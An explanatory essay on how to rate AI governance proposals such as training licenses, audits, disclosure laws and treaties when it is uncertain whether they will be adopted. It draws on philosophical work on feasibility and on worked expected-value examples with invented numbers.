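# How to evaluate AI governance proposals when their adoption is uncertain

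## What is being judged, and three ways to judge it

AI governance proposals are plans for controlling how people build and use artificial intelligence, such as bills, treaties, agency rules and voluntary promises by companies. Lawmakers, funders and campaigners use researchers' published assessments of these plans to decide what to back. Many of the more demanding plans have not become law. By mid-October 2026 the United States Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anyone who rates a proposal therefore has to decide how to treat the chance that it will never take effect.

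A license for training frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, would require a developer to get the government's permission before starting a large training run. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with such a permit, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Suppose an analyst looks at the permit alone, apart from the bill's ban, and gives it 9 out of 10 because she concludes that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than any rival measure. She also puts its chance of passing in the next few years at one in twenty. She could publish the 9, something close to zero, or a figure that depends on what would happen if her readers pushed for the permit. Each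 is a sensible answer to a different question, but readers will be misled if they mistake one for another.

### What the proposals would do

Licensing forbids an activity until the government permits it, so its effect depends on which activity needs the license. If only release does, the developer can still train the model and use it in-house. Requiring a license for training restricts developers earlier, but the regulator then has to judge a model that does not exist yet. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, Sanders and Casar want to cover both activities by requiring companies to get authorization to develop or distribute advanced models and approval for each model before deployment.

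The usual way to decide which models fall under such a rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The House version of the bill generally sets it at 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic), and the head of a new department would adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Computation is an attractive stand-in for danger because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

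In an audit, an outsider inspects a developer's models or safety practices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated a draft bill in October 2026 under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the verdict, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Disclosure duties are lighter, because they only require the developer to publish its test results, safety plans or accident reports, or give them to a regulator.

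A treaty to halt development is the most ambitious of these measures because it needs the consent of several governments and some way for each to check on the others. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, their bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This would commit the United States to seeking a treaty but would not produce one.

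Bills often combine these measures, so a single rating of "the bill" can cover several things at once. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes makes this complaint about coverage of the Sanders-Casar bill, which combines a temporary pause, a new federal agency and a permanent prohibition. An analyst could rate the agency highly and the pause poorly.

### The stages a proposal has to survive

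Adoption is the formal act that puts a measure in force. For the Sanders-Casar bill, this means clearing committee and passing in both chambers, then getting the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The Standard reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. His signature therefore looks improbable. A veto alone can stop a bill that has passed the legislature, as happened in September 2024 when California's governor vetoed SB-1047, a frontier AI bill.

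The next step is implementation, which means carrying out an adopted measure through staff, rules, tests and enforcement. A slow or underfunded agency weakens most laws. But a slow start would make the Sanders-Casar bill stricter, possibly for years, because its pause on advanced development would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

A measure then has to stay in force. A later Congress can repeal it, a court can strike it down, or a higher level of government can displace it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft Senate negotiators were preparing in September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws. Voluntary commitments can lapse even more easily. OpenAI's published 2023 approach to frontier risk assigned part of the work to its Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded.

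People use the word "feasible" for all of these stages. A measure is politically feasible if those with the power to adopt it would do so. It is technically feasible if the necessary tools and knowledge exist or can be built in time, and institutionally feasible if some body has, or could acquire, the authority, staff and information to run it. The objection that a training license cannot pass is different from the objection that no agency could administer it, and evidence against one may not weaken the other.

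### Three ratings for one license

*As-if-adopted evaluation* judges a proposal by the effects it would have if it were in force, regardless of whether it will be. The analyst's 9 out of 10 is such a rating. She compares the effects with a baseline, the future without the measure, which may include other laws. Although she sets aside the odds of adoption, she must still consider whether the inspectors would be competent and the tests reliable. If the agency would be short of engineers, the license would have worse effects, and she should lower the 9.

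*Probability-weighted evaluation* multiplies a proposal's value if adopted by its chance of adoption. The license's score then falls to 0.45, while a modest disclosure law worth 3 out of 10, with an even chance of passing, scores 1.5. The disclosure law now ranks above the license, even though the value of each if adopted hasn't changed.

The *value of support* is the difference that backing a proposal makes, and neither calculation gives it. A campaign adds nothing directly if it cannot shift the license's one-in-twenty chance, or if it backs a bill that would pass anyway. But backing a proposal can also change the chances of other measures, especially a fallback measure, which is a weaker one that may be adopted if the preferred one fails. Anthropic's draft is a plausible fallback for supporters of licensing. The Straits Times reports that the draft would let the government block a model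 only with a judge's approval, and only where there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. If a loud campaign for licensing made that draft look moderate and helped it pass, the campaign would deserve part of the credit. The campaign could also divide the people who would otherwise have voted for the draft, and then the value of supporting the license could be negative even though the license itself is excellent.

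### Which decision needs which rating

A legislator voting on the floor can mostly ignore the odds of adoption. Her vote affects the law only if it decides the result, and in that case she is choosing between the license in force and the baseline, so she needs the as-if-adopted rating. When the bill is certain to fail, her vote is a public statement, and she needs the value of support. The value of support also applies to deciding whether to sponsor a bill, or which of several to spend a year on.

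As-if-adopted evaluation is again the right tool for an analyst comparing designs, such as a license to train against a license to release, or one compute threshold against another. The Sanders-Casar bill shows why the score should exclude the odds of adoption. In September 2026 a Republican Congress stood in the bill's way. In November, by Landes's account, Democrats won both chambers, although The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* cautioned that moderates might not endorse the bill. An analyst who had included the odds in her rating would have had to reconsider it that month, even though the design had not changed. Her readers would also have been unable to tell whether a score of 0.45 reflected a poor design or low odds of adoption.

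*Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, separates work that maps what governments and companies could do from work that sets priorities and proposes concrete policies. Anyone doing the second kind needs some view of how the policies they recommend would be adopted.

A funder choosing a campaign needs to know the value of support per dollar, and so has to estimate how much the money would change the chances of adoption for the license and its fallbacks. The chance of adoption alone is a poor substitute, because a bill that is very likely to pass may not need the money. The value of support is by far the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, and a funder may be tempted to use a published rating instead.

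A company preparing to comply is in the simplest position. As long as it does not lobby, it can treat the law's chance of passing as outside its control and use probability-weighted evaluation, with its own costs in place of the public benefit. Even an unlikely law may justify some planning. During the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, for example, no one could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model or deploy an unreleased one, so a developer with a large model half finished may need to plan for even a small chance of that. Once the company starts to lobby, it faces the same problem as the funder, because it is trying to change the odds.

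### How published assessments choose

People who assess AI proposals rarely say which of these ratings they are giving, but you can tell from their methods. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a Harvard tool that scores the text of a law, bill or executive order from 0 to 100 on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a weighted rubric. For instance, requirements to test and evaluate models make up 25 percent of the safety score, and protections for whistleblowers 10 percent. The software splits the text into overlapping 200-word passages, turns each passage and each of the 31 rubric lines into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and keeps the closest match for each line. The European Union's AI Act scores 61.41 on safety and security and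 52.89 on national security.

The scores don't account for a proposal's chance of adoption. None of the five rubrics has a line for political support, and the researchers say they measure relevance and alignment rather than effectiveness or desirability. The scores barely account for implementation either. The antitrust rubric gives 20 percent to enforcement capacity, but the software only detects language about staff and funding. Several of the 24 experts whom the team interviewed warned that a policy's impact depends on money and enforcement over many years, and one wanted an enforcement line in every rubric. Experts also pointed out that legislative traction and policy quality don't always go together, which is a good reason to assess them separately.

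Like as-if-adopted evaluation, the Harvard tool ignores the odds of adoption, but it scores what a text is about rather than what the proposal would do if adopted. It cannot distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it, so a bill that freed frontier developers from safety testing might score well on testing. A training license would also score oddly. Its safety points would come mainly from the tests and audits attached to it, because the rubrics' short descriptions mention licensing by name only once, alongside export controls under national security.

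Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. The 20 documents the team chose as models of safety policy scored higher on average on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). Carvão and colleagues read this as real overlap between the two subjects, but concede that the technique tends to push scores toward the middle of the range. Under either explanation, a legislator would learn almost nothing about which of two bills to vote for from scores of 55 and 53.

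*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five American proposals without scoring them: OpenAI's approach to frontier risk, a framework from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, SB-1047, and an outline by four senators. For each proposal, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues ask why, what, who and how to govern, then use the answers to work out what would have to be true for it to succeed. Four of the five depend on a government with enough technical talent for jobs such as setting standards. Four assume that independent auditors exist and can do the work, although earlier research had found that some auditors lack independence and that audit standards are often poorly drawn up. All five assume that disclosures from developers are useful.

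Narayanan and colleagues also leave out the chance of adoption. They mention the veto of SB-1047 when they explain why they included the bill, then examine it exactly as they do the others. They treat political will as a matter of implementation, something officials need in order to hire technical staff and govern companies that resist. The comparison is best read as groundwork for an as-if-adopted evaluation, since it spells out the conditions and leaves the verdict to the reader. It is quite informative about the training license. Two of the five proposals, the scholars' paper and the senators' outline, include licensing, which needs an oversight body, compliance from developers, and terms that do not shut out smaller firms. Mandatory reports from those who buy and sell computing power would be easier to set up.

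The CSET team also suggests investing in the conditions that several proposals share before anyone knows which proposal will prevail. All five need channels for passing information between developers, users and government, so money spent on those channels would help whichever one went ahead. Narayanan and colleagues argue for this mainly from uncertainty about the technology, but the argument applies just as well to uncertainty about Congress, and it doesn't require anyone to assign probabilities.

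*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models predict the course of a policy, treats adoption as a separate question. The model first forecasts whether the measure will pass, so that no one scores the effects of a bill the model expected to fail. It separately forecasts which of 34 kinds of actor the measure would affect, and whether it would help or harm each of them. A company wondering whether to prepare for a training license could use both the odds of passage and the forecast harm to firms like itself, whereas an analyst comparing two designs could ignore the odds.

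## What philosophers mean by feasible

The analyst's one-in-twenty estimate for the training license combines what Congress is able to do with what it wants to do. Political philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether to separate the two. Most of their examples concern poverty, climate or social justice, but their answers also bear on what a critic has shown when he calls a licensing law infeasible.

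### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They then distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, which only make it less likely.

Some hard constraints are temporary, or apply to one agent and not another. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith gives the example of a construction project's budget limit, which may be higher next year. She also speaks no Portuguese, but could take a class. Soft constraints include the economic system, entrenched institutions, religion and culture. A capitalist economy, for example, makes socialist reforms harder to carry out, but not impossible. If a training license requires a test that nobody yet knows how to build, that is a hard constraint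 until someone works it out. Public distrust of regulators would be a soft constraint on the same license.

Lawford-Smith turns this into two definitions. Write P(O | A) for the probability of an outcome O given that some agent takes an action A. The outcome is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if at least one available action gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0

Its degree of feasibility is its probability given the best action available:

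SF(O) = P(O | best A)

She thinks the yes-or-no version is nearly useless in politics, because a lenient test lets almost everything through and a strict one rules out very good outcomes that people might have achieved. The scale is more useful because it separates cases that a lenient test would treat alike. If a vineyard's grapes will soon rot, a fruit-pickers' union can almost certainly bring them in, whereas a lone picker has a tiny chance at most, but a lenient test would pass both. Chahboun, in *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as ‘conditional probability’*, defends a middle position on which an outcome is feasible only if an attempt would have a reasonable chance of success.

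The word "best" matters in the second definition. A window is breakable if throwing a brick at it would break it, even though staring at it would not. Similarly, the failure of one badly drafted licensing bill is weak evidence about how feasible licensing is.

### Could, but will not

Lawford-Smith's probabilities are conditional on the agent trying. She leaves out the agent's own reluctance because people could otherwise escape a demand by not wanting to meet it. Other people's reluctance does count, as a soft constraint. For example, letting North Koreans leave is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, who need only decide to do it, but taking them in is not very feasible for Australia, which would need his consent.

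Suppose a licensing law needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100 members and has 30 supporters. Assume the legislature has the legal power to enact the law and nobody can veto it. On Lawford-Smith's account, adoption is highly feasible for the legislature, because it would almost certainly succeed if it chose to act. The legislature counts as an agent because it has a procedure for turning its members' votes into one decision. Adoption is much less feasible for any one of the 30 supporters. Her best option may be to give a speech or trade votes, and the other members' views are part of the circumstances she has to work in. An outside campaign is in much the same position.

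These figures differ from the one-in-twenty forecast because the forecast includes the chance that the legislature will want the law. Lawford-Smith distinguishes feasibility from likelihood, and warns that it would be foolish to rely on someone you cannot influence merely because he could act. She also does not treat an action as less feasible because it takes more effort. A man may have to spend all his time and money staging his wife's favorite opera to save their marriage, but staging it is still feasible. A vote that would lose a legislator her seat is likewise hard but feasible.

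A treaty to halt AI development is different because there is no world legislature to adopt it on behalf of every government. Global poverty would end if every country took certain steps that each is able to take. Lawford-Smith declines to call that outcome feasible, because that would ignore how hard it is to get countries to act together. Likewise, for each government considering the treaty, the other governments are a soft constraint.

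### Estlund on unwillingness

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, grants that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. But he denies that even a predictable failure to do something shows that people cannot do it. In his view, a person is able to do something if she would usually succeed by trying and persisting. It is possible to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, but nobody has the ability to do it. A majority that wants to pass a bill is able to pass it.

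His harder case is Bill, who cannot bring himself to try. Bill dumps his garbage by the road because he is too selfish to dispose of it properly, and he wishes he had more willpower. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness releases him from the duty not to dump. Bill would still have that duty if everyone else were just as selfish. If a trait could cancel a duty merely by being part of human nature, people who were cruel by nature would have no duty to stop being cruel.

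Estlund leaves open whether phobias and compulsions are different. He also distinguishes having an excuse from having no duty. Someone too afraid of heights to cross a glass bridge and save lives may deserve little blame, but that does not make it right to stay put.

Most of the 70 members who oppose or ignore the licensing law are in a weaker position than Bill, because they could vote for it tomorrow and have decided not to. If the legislature ought to pass the law, their predictable refusal doesn't change that, though pressure from voters or donors might excuse some of them a little. But Estlund's argument doesn't show that the law is good. Some of the 70 may have read the bill and concluded that it would do harm, and answering them requires an argument about its effects.

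Other philosophers have resisted Estlund's view. Southwood, in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, treats it as natural to suppose that people have no duty to do what human nature prevents them from bringing themselves to do, and describes Estlund as attacking apparent common sense. David Wiens disputes the claim that Bill can still do what he cannot will himself to do, and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*. This dispute usually doesn't matter for the legislature, because few members are literally incapable of voting yes.

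Estlund's running example is an imaginary economy, devised by Joseph Carens, in which the state equalizes everyone's income and people still work to earn as much as they can before tax. Estlund argues that a society might have a duty to set up this system and comply with it, even if it should not set it up given that people will slack off. But he concedes that a serious proposal to build it would be worthless if it ignored how people would behave. This concession matters more for AI policy, because AI governance proposals are usually serious proposals. His argument therefore defends the claim that a legislature ought to pass and enforce a licensing law, even if it probably won't, but it doesn't support advising a funder to spend this year's money on one.

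### Professor Procrastinate and the unenforced law

Estlund uses a puzzle to explain how it can be right to set up and comply with a system, yet wrong to set it up. Holly Smith published the puzzle in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter took it up in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and nothing stops him from writing the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the journal will find someone less suitable. The puzzle is whether he should accept.

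A government that would adopt a licensing law but not enforce it faces the same question. The values below are invented and serve only to rank the outcomes.

| Course of action | Professor | Government | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it on and follow through | Accepts and writes the review | Adopts the license and enforces it | 10 |
| Turn it down | Declines, and someone else writes a weaker review | Keeps a modest disclosure law | 6 |
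| Take it on and fail | Accepts and writes nothing | Adopts the license and ignores it | 0 |

Actualists judge each choice by what would in fact follow it. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 6, so the professor ought to decline. Possibilists look for the best course he could follow over time, which is to accept and write the review, worth 10. Accepting is part of that course, so he ought to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that the two camps can agree about everything he is able to do and still disagree about whether his future free choices affect what he ought to do now.

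In the government's case, the actualist compares the unenforced license (0) with the disclosure law (6) and advises against adopting the license. The possibilist replies that the government ought to adopt the license because it could enforce it, which would be worth 10. Both verdicts depend on how the outcomes are ranked. An unenforced license might well be worse than the disclosure law if it replaced that law, or if careful developers paid to comply while reckless ones ignored it. If it did no harm and left the disclosure law in place, even an actualist would not object to adopting it.

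Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they hold both that Professor Procrastinate ought to decline the review and that he ought to accept and write it. To make these claims consistent, they deny that a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each of them. Estlund compares this to steak sauce, which is good to have with steak and may be no use without it. In a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter point out that Procrastinate ought to decline only because he would not write the review. If he accepted and wrote it, that reason would disappear, and he would have done everything he ought.

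So the verdict depends on which options are being compared, as they say in another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009). On their view, the government ought to adopt and enforce the license, but they would say no if asked only whether it ought to adopt it.

Both theories have implications that are hard to accept. The possibilist must tell Procrastinate to accept even if his failure would lead to a suicide. Possibilists usually answer that he also has a conditional duty to decline if he won't do the work. The actualist must tell a murderer to kill one person today if he would otherwise choose to kill ten tomorrow. Actualism also seems to excuse people too easily, since a government notorious for neglecting its laws would have no duty to pass a good one.

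Philosophers disagree less about what to advise someone else. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts that a friend may have to give Procrastinate advice that is strictly false. In his example, hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told, so you should not tell him to turn right. On this view, an adviser who is sure that the government will neglect the license should recommend against adopting it, even if the government has a duty to adopt and enforce it. Timmerman describes a separate, practical "ought" that also takes the agent's failings into account.

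It also matters who would fail to enforce the law. Michael Zimmerman, another possibilist, says that what counts is what the agent can control. If a legislature passes the license and a later administration refuses to apply it, the legislature never fully controlled enforcement, so a possibilist could also advise it not to pass the law. The puzzle returns when a legislature creates the licensing agency and then refuses every year to fund it. But that legislature may be able to fund the agency through license fees from the start. Philosophers called securitists treat a future failure as fixed only if the agent cannot prevent it by what she does now, so they could tell the legislature to adopt the license with that funding written into the law.

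Both camps usually write as if there were a settled fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers another solution for those who think free choice requires an open future. Government advisers can rarely rely on such a fact anyway. With the values in the table, adopting the license is the better choice if the chance of enforcement exceeds 60 percent.

### Moving the limit

According to Wiens, feasibility depends on resources. His feasibility frontier extends the production frontier from economics, which marks the most an economy can make with its labor, land and machines. Wiens also counts institutions, knowledge and people's motivation as resources. An arrangement is feasible if people could reach it with the resources they have, including by using those resources to build up others.

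A training license would require test designers, inspectors, money and political support. A government might have enough of these for the license or for a serious accident-reporting system, but not for both. Anyone who assessed the two proposals separately would miss this. Wiens counts motivation as a resource, so he may consider a law infeasible that Lawford-Smith would call feasible but unlikely. *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* objects that Wiens, like Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, describes the constraints from the outside, whereas guiding action requires the decision-maker's point of view.

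A designer can sometimes change what other people are willing to do. Budolfson (2021) argues this in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, against a popular argument among self-described realists. They assume that nations act only in the interests of their current citizens. Since deep emissions cuts would leave the citizens of rich countries worse off, they conclude that a feasible treaty must compensate those countries. In Eric Posner, David Weisbach and Cass Sunstein's version, poor countries with more to lose from climate change would pay the compensation.

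Budolfson replies that the conclusion doesn't follow even if nations are that selfish, because a nation's interests depend on what other nations do. If enough of them put duties on its exports, it may do better by cutting emissions than by refusing. But simple threats of this kind may fail because everyone knows the target can retaliate.

He therefore designs a treaty in which members trade permits under an emissions cap. The cap is loose enough at first that no country has to make costly cuts, and it falls every year. Members may charge duties on imports from countries that don't comply. Each new member adds a market where outsiders pay these duties, so staying out becomes more expensive. Over several decades, even reluctant countries find it cheaper to join, and then cheaper to stay than to leave.

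Budolfson calls features that each improve the odds of success without guaranteeing it "feasibility wedges". One is to launch the treaty early in the term of a sympathetic American president. Another is to have a central administrator hold the import duties for a year, then pay them out only to countries that complied. He admits that hostile powers could still wreck the plan, and he doesn't estimate its chances. He is persuasive on the narrower point that "governments would never agree" is a weak objection to a treaty whose terms would change what governments want. A treaty against superintelligence could include the same penalties on outsiders, but the gentle start would be a poor fit if the danger could arrive within a few years.

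### What refusal changes in a rating

If a hard constraint makes the training license impossible, the analyst should take it off her list until the constraint lifts. Until then, the future she rated 9 out of 10, with the license in force, can't happen. If the only obstacle is that legislators don't want to pass it, her score still applies. Their refusal matters to third parties, such as a funder or the sponsor of a rival bill, who may do better to put their effort elsewhere. But the legislators can't use their own unwillingness to justify voting down a good law.

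The government's unwillingness to enforce the license lowers the license's rating, just as a shortage of engineers at the agency would. The analyst could publish two ratings, perhaps a 9 if the license is properly enforced and a 3 if it is run as this government would run it. A legislator deciding whether to adopt the license needs the 3, unless she can also secure enforcement. The difference between the ratings shows how much better enforcement would improve the result.

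Wiens would object to ignoring motivation when deciding whether an option is open, and the realists whom Budolfson criticizes would rule out any treaty that went against a powerful country's interests. Some actualists would object to blaming the legislators. Holly Smith, in her early work, and Jordan Howard Sobel reject Jackson and Pargetter's pair of conflicting duties. They think a legislature that would certainly neglect the license does nothing wrong by declining to pass it. Even they would not excuse a legislature that would enforce the law well but prefers not to have it.

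Deadlock is harder to classify. Suppose 60 of the 100 members want a license, but they are split between two drafts, and each half would rather have nothing than the other's version. Each of the 60 could vote for either draft, yet all of them may sincerely say that they tried to pass one. Erman complains in *What is Political About Political Feasibility?* that philosophers have paid too little attention to what is specifically political about feasibility, and deadlock seems to be an example. Lawford-Smith's definition implies that the legislature could pass a license, since its procedure allows it to choose a draft. A campaigner would find it more useful to know that the obstacle is a disagreement between supporters, because a compromise draft might remove it.

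## Calculating a proposal's value when adoption is uncertain

A funder who knows why a licensing proposal is stalled must still decide whether to prefer it to a weaker bill with less opposition. To compare them by probability-weighted evaluation, she needs a figure for each, which she can calculate by combining separate estimates.

Start with what the license would achieve if it took effect, worked as intended and lasted. Subtract what it would cost developers, users and taxpayers, and call the result N, for net benefit. Write a for the chance of adoption, i for the chance of implementation once the law has passed, and s for the chance that the law then stays in force. The license's expected value is

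V = a × i × s × N

Suppose N is 250 points on some scale of avoided harm, a is 8 percent, i is 50 percent and s is 80 percent. The as-if-adopted value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 250, or 100 points. Multiplying that by a, the probability of adoption, gives a probability-weighted value V of 8 points.

The formula counts every failure as zero, which is often wrong. A license that nobody enforces may still make careful developers hire lawyers and fill in forms. If that costs C points, the formula becomes

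V = a × [i × s × N − (1 − i) × C]

With C at 20, the license is worth 0.08 × (100 − 10), or 7.2.

A law that is repealed early also delivers part of its value. Suppose a law produces 20 points a year for five years, with a 10 percent chance of repeal before each new year. It has a 66 percent chance of lasting all five years, so the simple formula gives it 66 of a possible 100 points. But that leaves out the good the law does before a repeal. If Congress repeals it after three years, it has still produced 60 points. Multiplying each year's 20 points by the chance that the law is still in force, then adding the results, gives 20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66), or 82 points.

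### Seventy agreements

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of multiplication famous in their book *Implementation* (1973). They studied a federal jobs program in Oakland, California, that had money and goodwill but created few jobs in its first years. By their count, the program required 70 separate agreements. If each agreement has a 99 percent chance of being reached, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all 70 is 0.99^70, or about 49 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to about 3 percent, and at 90 percent, to less than one in a thousand. Under these assumptions, a program can fail even when almost everyone involved is willing to help.

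By the same reasoning, almost no federal program should succeed, yet some do. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that this paradox depends on the model's assumptions and computations. He found no empirical basis for the range of probabilities, and he thought the model fit only one special case of how governments carry out programs.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the agreements are independent. Without that assumption, a 99 percent chance of getting each agreement is compatible with anything from a 30 to a 99 percent chance of getting all 70. The chance is 99 percent if every agreement depends on whether the mayor supports the program, because they then succeed or fail together. It is 30 percent if no two agreements ever fail together, because each one then adds its own percentage point of risk.

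Multiplying the chances of each step is correct if each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a licensing bill has a 30 percent chance in the House and, judged on its own, a 30 percent chance in the Senate. Multiplying those gives 9 percent. But passing the House shows that the bill has support, which might raise its Senate chance to 70 percent. The right answer would then be 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent. An analyst who estimates a bill's many hurdles separately will usually be too pessimistic, because the same party, president or public mood affects most of them.

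People can also retry a step that fails. If each of the 70 agreements has a 90 percent chance and the officials get one fresh attempt at any that fail, each agreement's chance rises to 99 percent. The chance of getting all 70 rises from 0.06 percent to 49 percent.

A bill that fails may pass on a later attempt. Congress passed a strip-mining law in 1977 on the fourth attempt, according to a review of ten American environmental bills of the 1970s in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981). A licensing proposal with an 8 percent chance of passing on each of four attempts has a 28 percent chance of passing at least once if the attempts are independent, but they rarely are. There might instead be a 10 percent chance that the country is ready for licensing, in which case each attempt has an 80 percent chance, and otherwise no attempt can succeed.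 A single attempt would still have an 8 percent chance, but four attempts would have only a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An 8 percent forecast therefore needs a date and some explanation of what would make the next attempt different.

### One license and one disclosure law

Suppose the analyst has done all this and estimates that the license is worth 100 points if adopted and has an 8 percent chance of adoption. Its rival is a disclosure law worth 15 points if adopted, with a 60 percent chance of adoption. A funder could pay for a campaign for either one at the same price. All the numbers are invented.

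| | License | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Value if adopted | 100 | 15 |
| Chance of adoption | 8% | 60% |
| Probability-weighted value | 8 | 9 |
| Percentage points a campaign would add | 2 | 5 |
| Value of the campaign | 2 | 0.75 |
| Value if the license campaign also costs the disclosure law 10 points | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The license is worth far more than the disclosure law if both are adopted, but slightly less once each value is multiplied by the probability of adoption. The license leads again when the funder compares how much her money would add. Raising the license's chance of adoption by 2 percentage points adds 2 points of expected value (2 percent of 100), while raising the disclosure law's chance by 5 percentage points adds only 0.75 (5 percent of 15). Most of the disclosure law's 9 points of expected value don't depend on her funding.

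The last row adds a side effect. If the license campaign frightens moderates away from any AI law and cuts the disclosure law's chance from 60 to 50 percent, it gains 2 points and loses 1.5. The general formula for the value of support is a sum over every measure that the campaign affects:

value of support = Σ (change in chance × value if adopted) − cost of the campaign

The table leaves out the campaigns' cost because it is the same for both. The funder should prefer the license campaign if it lowers the disclosure law's chance of adoption by less than about 8 percentage points. If it lowers that chance by more than 13 points, the campaign does more harm than good. These limits are more useful to her than the 0.5 because nobody knows the real side effect in advance. The campaign could also help the disclosure law, and researchers use experiments on radical demands to try to measure which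 happens.

Adding the two laws' values together assumes that neither makes the other redundant. But a license would probably include disclosure duties. If its 100 points already cover everything the disclosure law would do, and the two bills' chances of passing are independent, the license campaign is worth 1.82 and the disclosure campaign 0.69. Including the side effect lowers the license campaign's value to 0.47. The campaigns rank in the same order as before, but the order could change if the weaker law were nearly as good as the stronger one.

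### When the chance and the value rise together

So far each measure has had one probability of passing and one value. But a licensing requirement might be much more likely to pass after a disaster, and also more valuable if the disaster has shown the models to be dangerous. Consider a different licensing requirement, and suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a severe AI incident in the next few years. After an incident, the requirement would have an 80 percent chance of passing and be worth 150 points. Without an incident, it would have a 10 percent chance of passing and be worth 60 points. Assume that the incident reveals an existing danger, and that the requirement would not have prevented the incident.

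The license's expected value is the sum over the two futures:

0.1 × 0.8 × 150 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 = 12 + 5.4 = 17.4

An analyst in a hurry would average first. The license's average chance is 17 percent and its average value is 69, and their product is only 11.7. She has lost a third of the value, because the license tends to pass in just those futures where it does the most good. In general,

average of (chance × value) = average chance × average value + covariance

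where the covariance measures how far the chance and the value rise and fall together. Here it is 5.7. It can also be negative. If legislators would write a panicked, sloppy license after an incident, worth 30 instead of 150, the true figure is 7.8 and the product of the averages, 9.7, is too high.

The license's "value if adopted" could now mean either of two numbers. If the legislature passed it today, before anyone knew whether an incident was coming, it would be worth 69 on average. In the futures where it does pass, it is worth an average of 17.4 ÷ 0.17, or about 102, because nearly half of those futures contain an incident. A legislator voting today needs the first number. The second is the right one to multiply by the 17 percent chance of adoption, but it would badly mislead her because it reflects the license's tendency to pass in futures where people need it most.

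A funder also has to consider the futures separately. One campaign might lobby now and raise the license's chance of adoption without an incident from 10 to 12 percent. Another might draft a careful bill and keep it ready, raising the chance of adoption after an incident from 80 to 90 percent. The lobbying adds more to the overall chance of adoption, 1.8 percentage points compared with 1. But the drafting has the higher expected value, at 1.5 (0.1 × 0.1 × 150) compared with about 1.1 (0.9 × 0.02 × 60) for the lobbying.

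### The dispute over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed getting such estimates from betting. In a decision market, people trade contracts on some outcome, such as a company's share price or a measure of national welfare, and the trades are canceled unless a particular decision is made. A second market covers the opposite decision. If traders expect a better outcome with the decision than without it, contracts trade at a higher price in the first market, which is a reason to go ahead. Hanson calls a government that follows such prices a futarchy.

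Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices reflect what is correlated with a decision, not necessarily what the decision causes. His example is a pair of markets on Tesla's share price, one conditional on the board firing Elon Musk and one on the board keeping him. A trader may think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but she has heard a rumor that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. A firing would make the rumor more credible, and such a chair might damage Tesla in other ways. So she bids less in the market where Musk is fired, even though she thinks firing him would help. The objection goes back at least to *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post that describes a society run by such markets making a wrong decision.

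The invented license has the same problem. Suppose a severe incident lowers the world's value by 500 points, and the license restores 150 of them. Traders are betting on the state of the world a few years from now. An incident occurs in 47 percent of the futures with the license, which average −133 points, and in only 2 percent of the futures without it, which average −12. Someone who read the prices naively would conclude that the license loses 121 points, when passing it today would gain 69.

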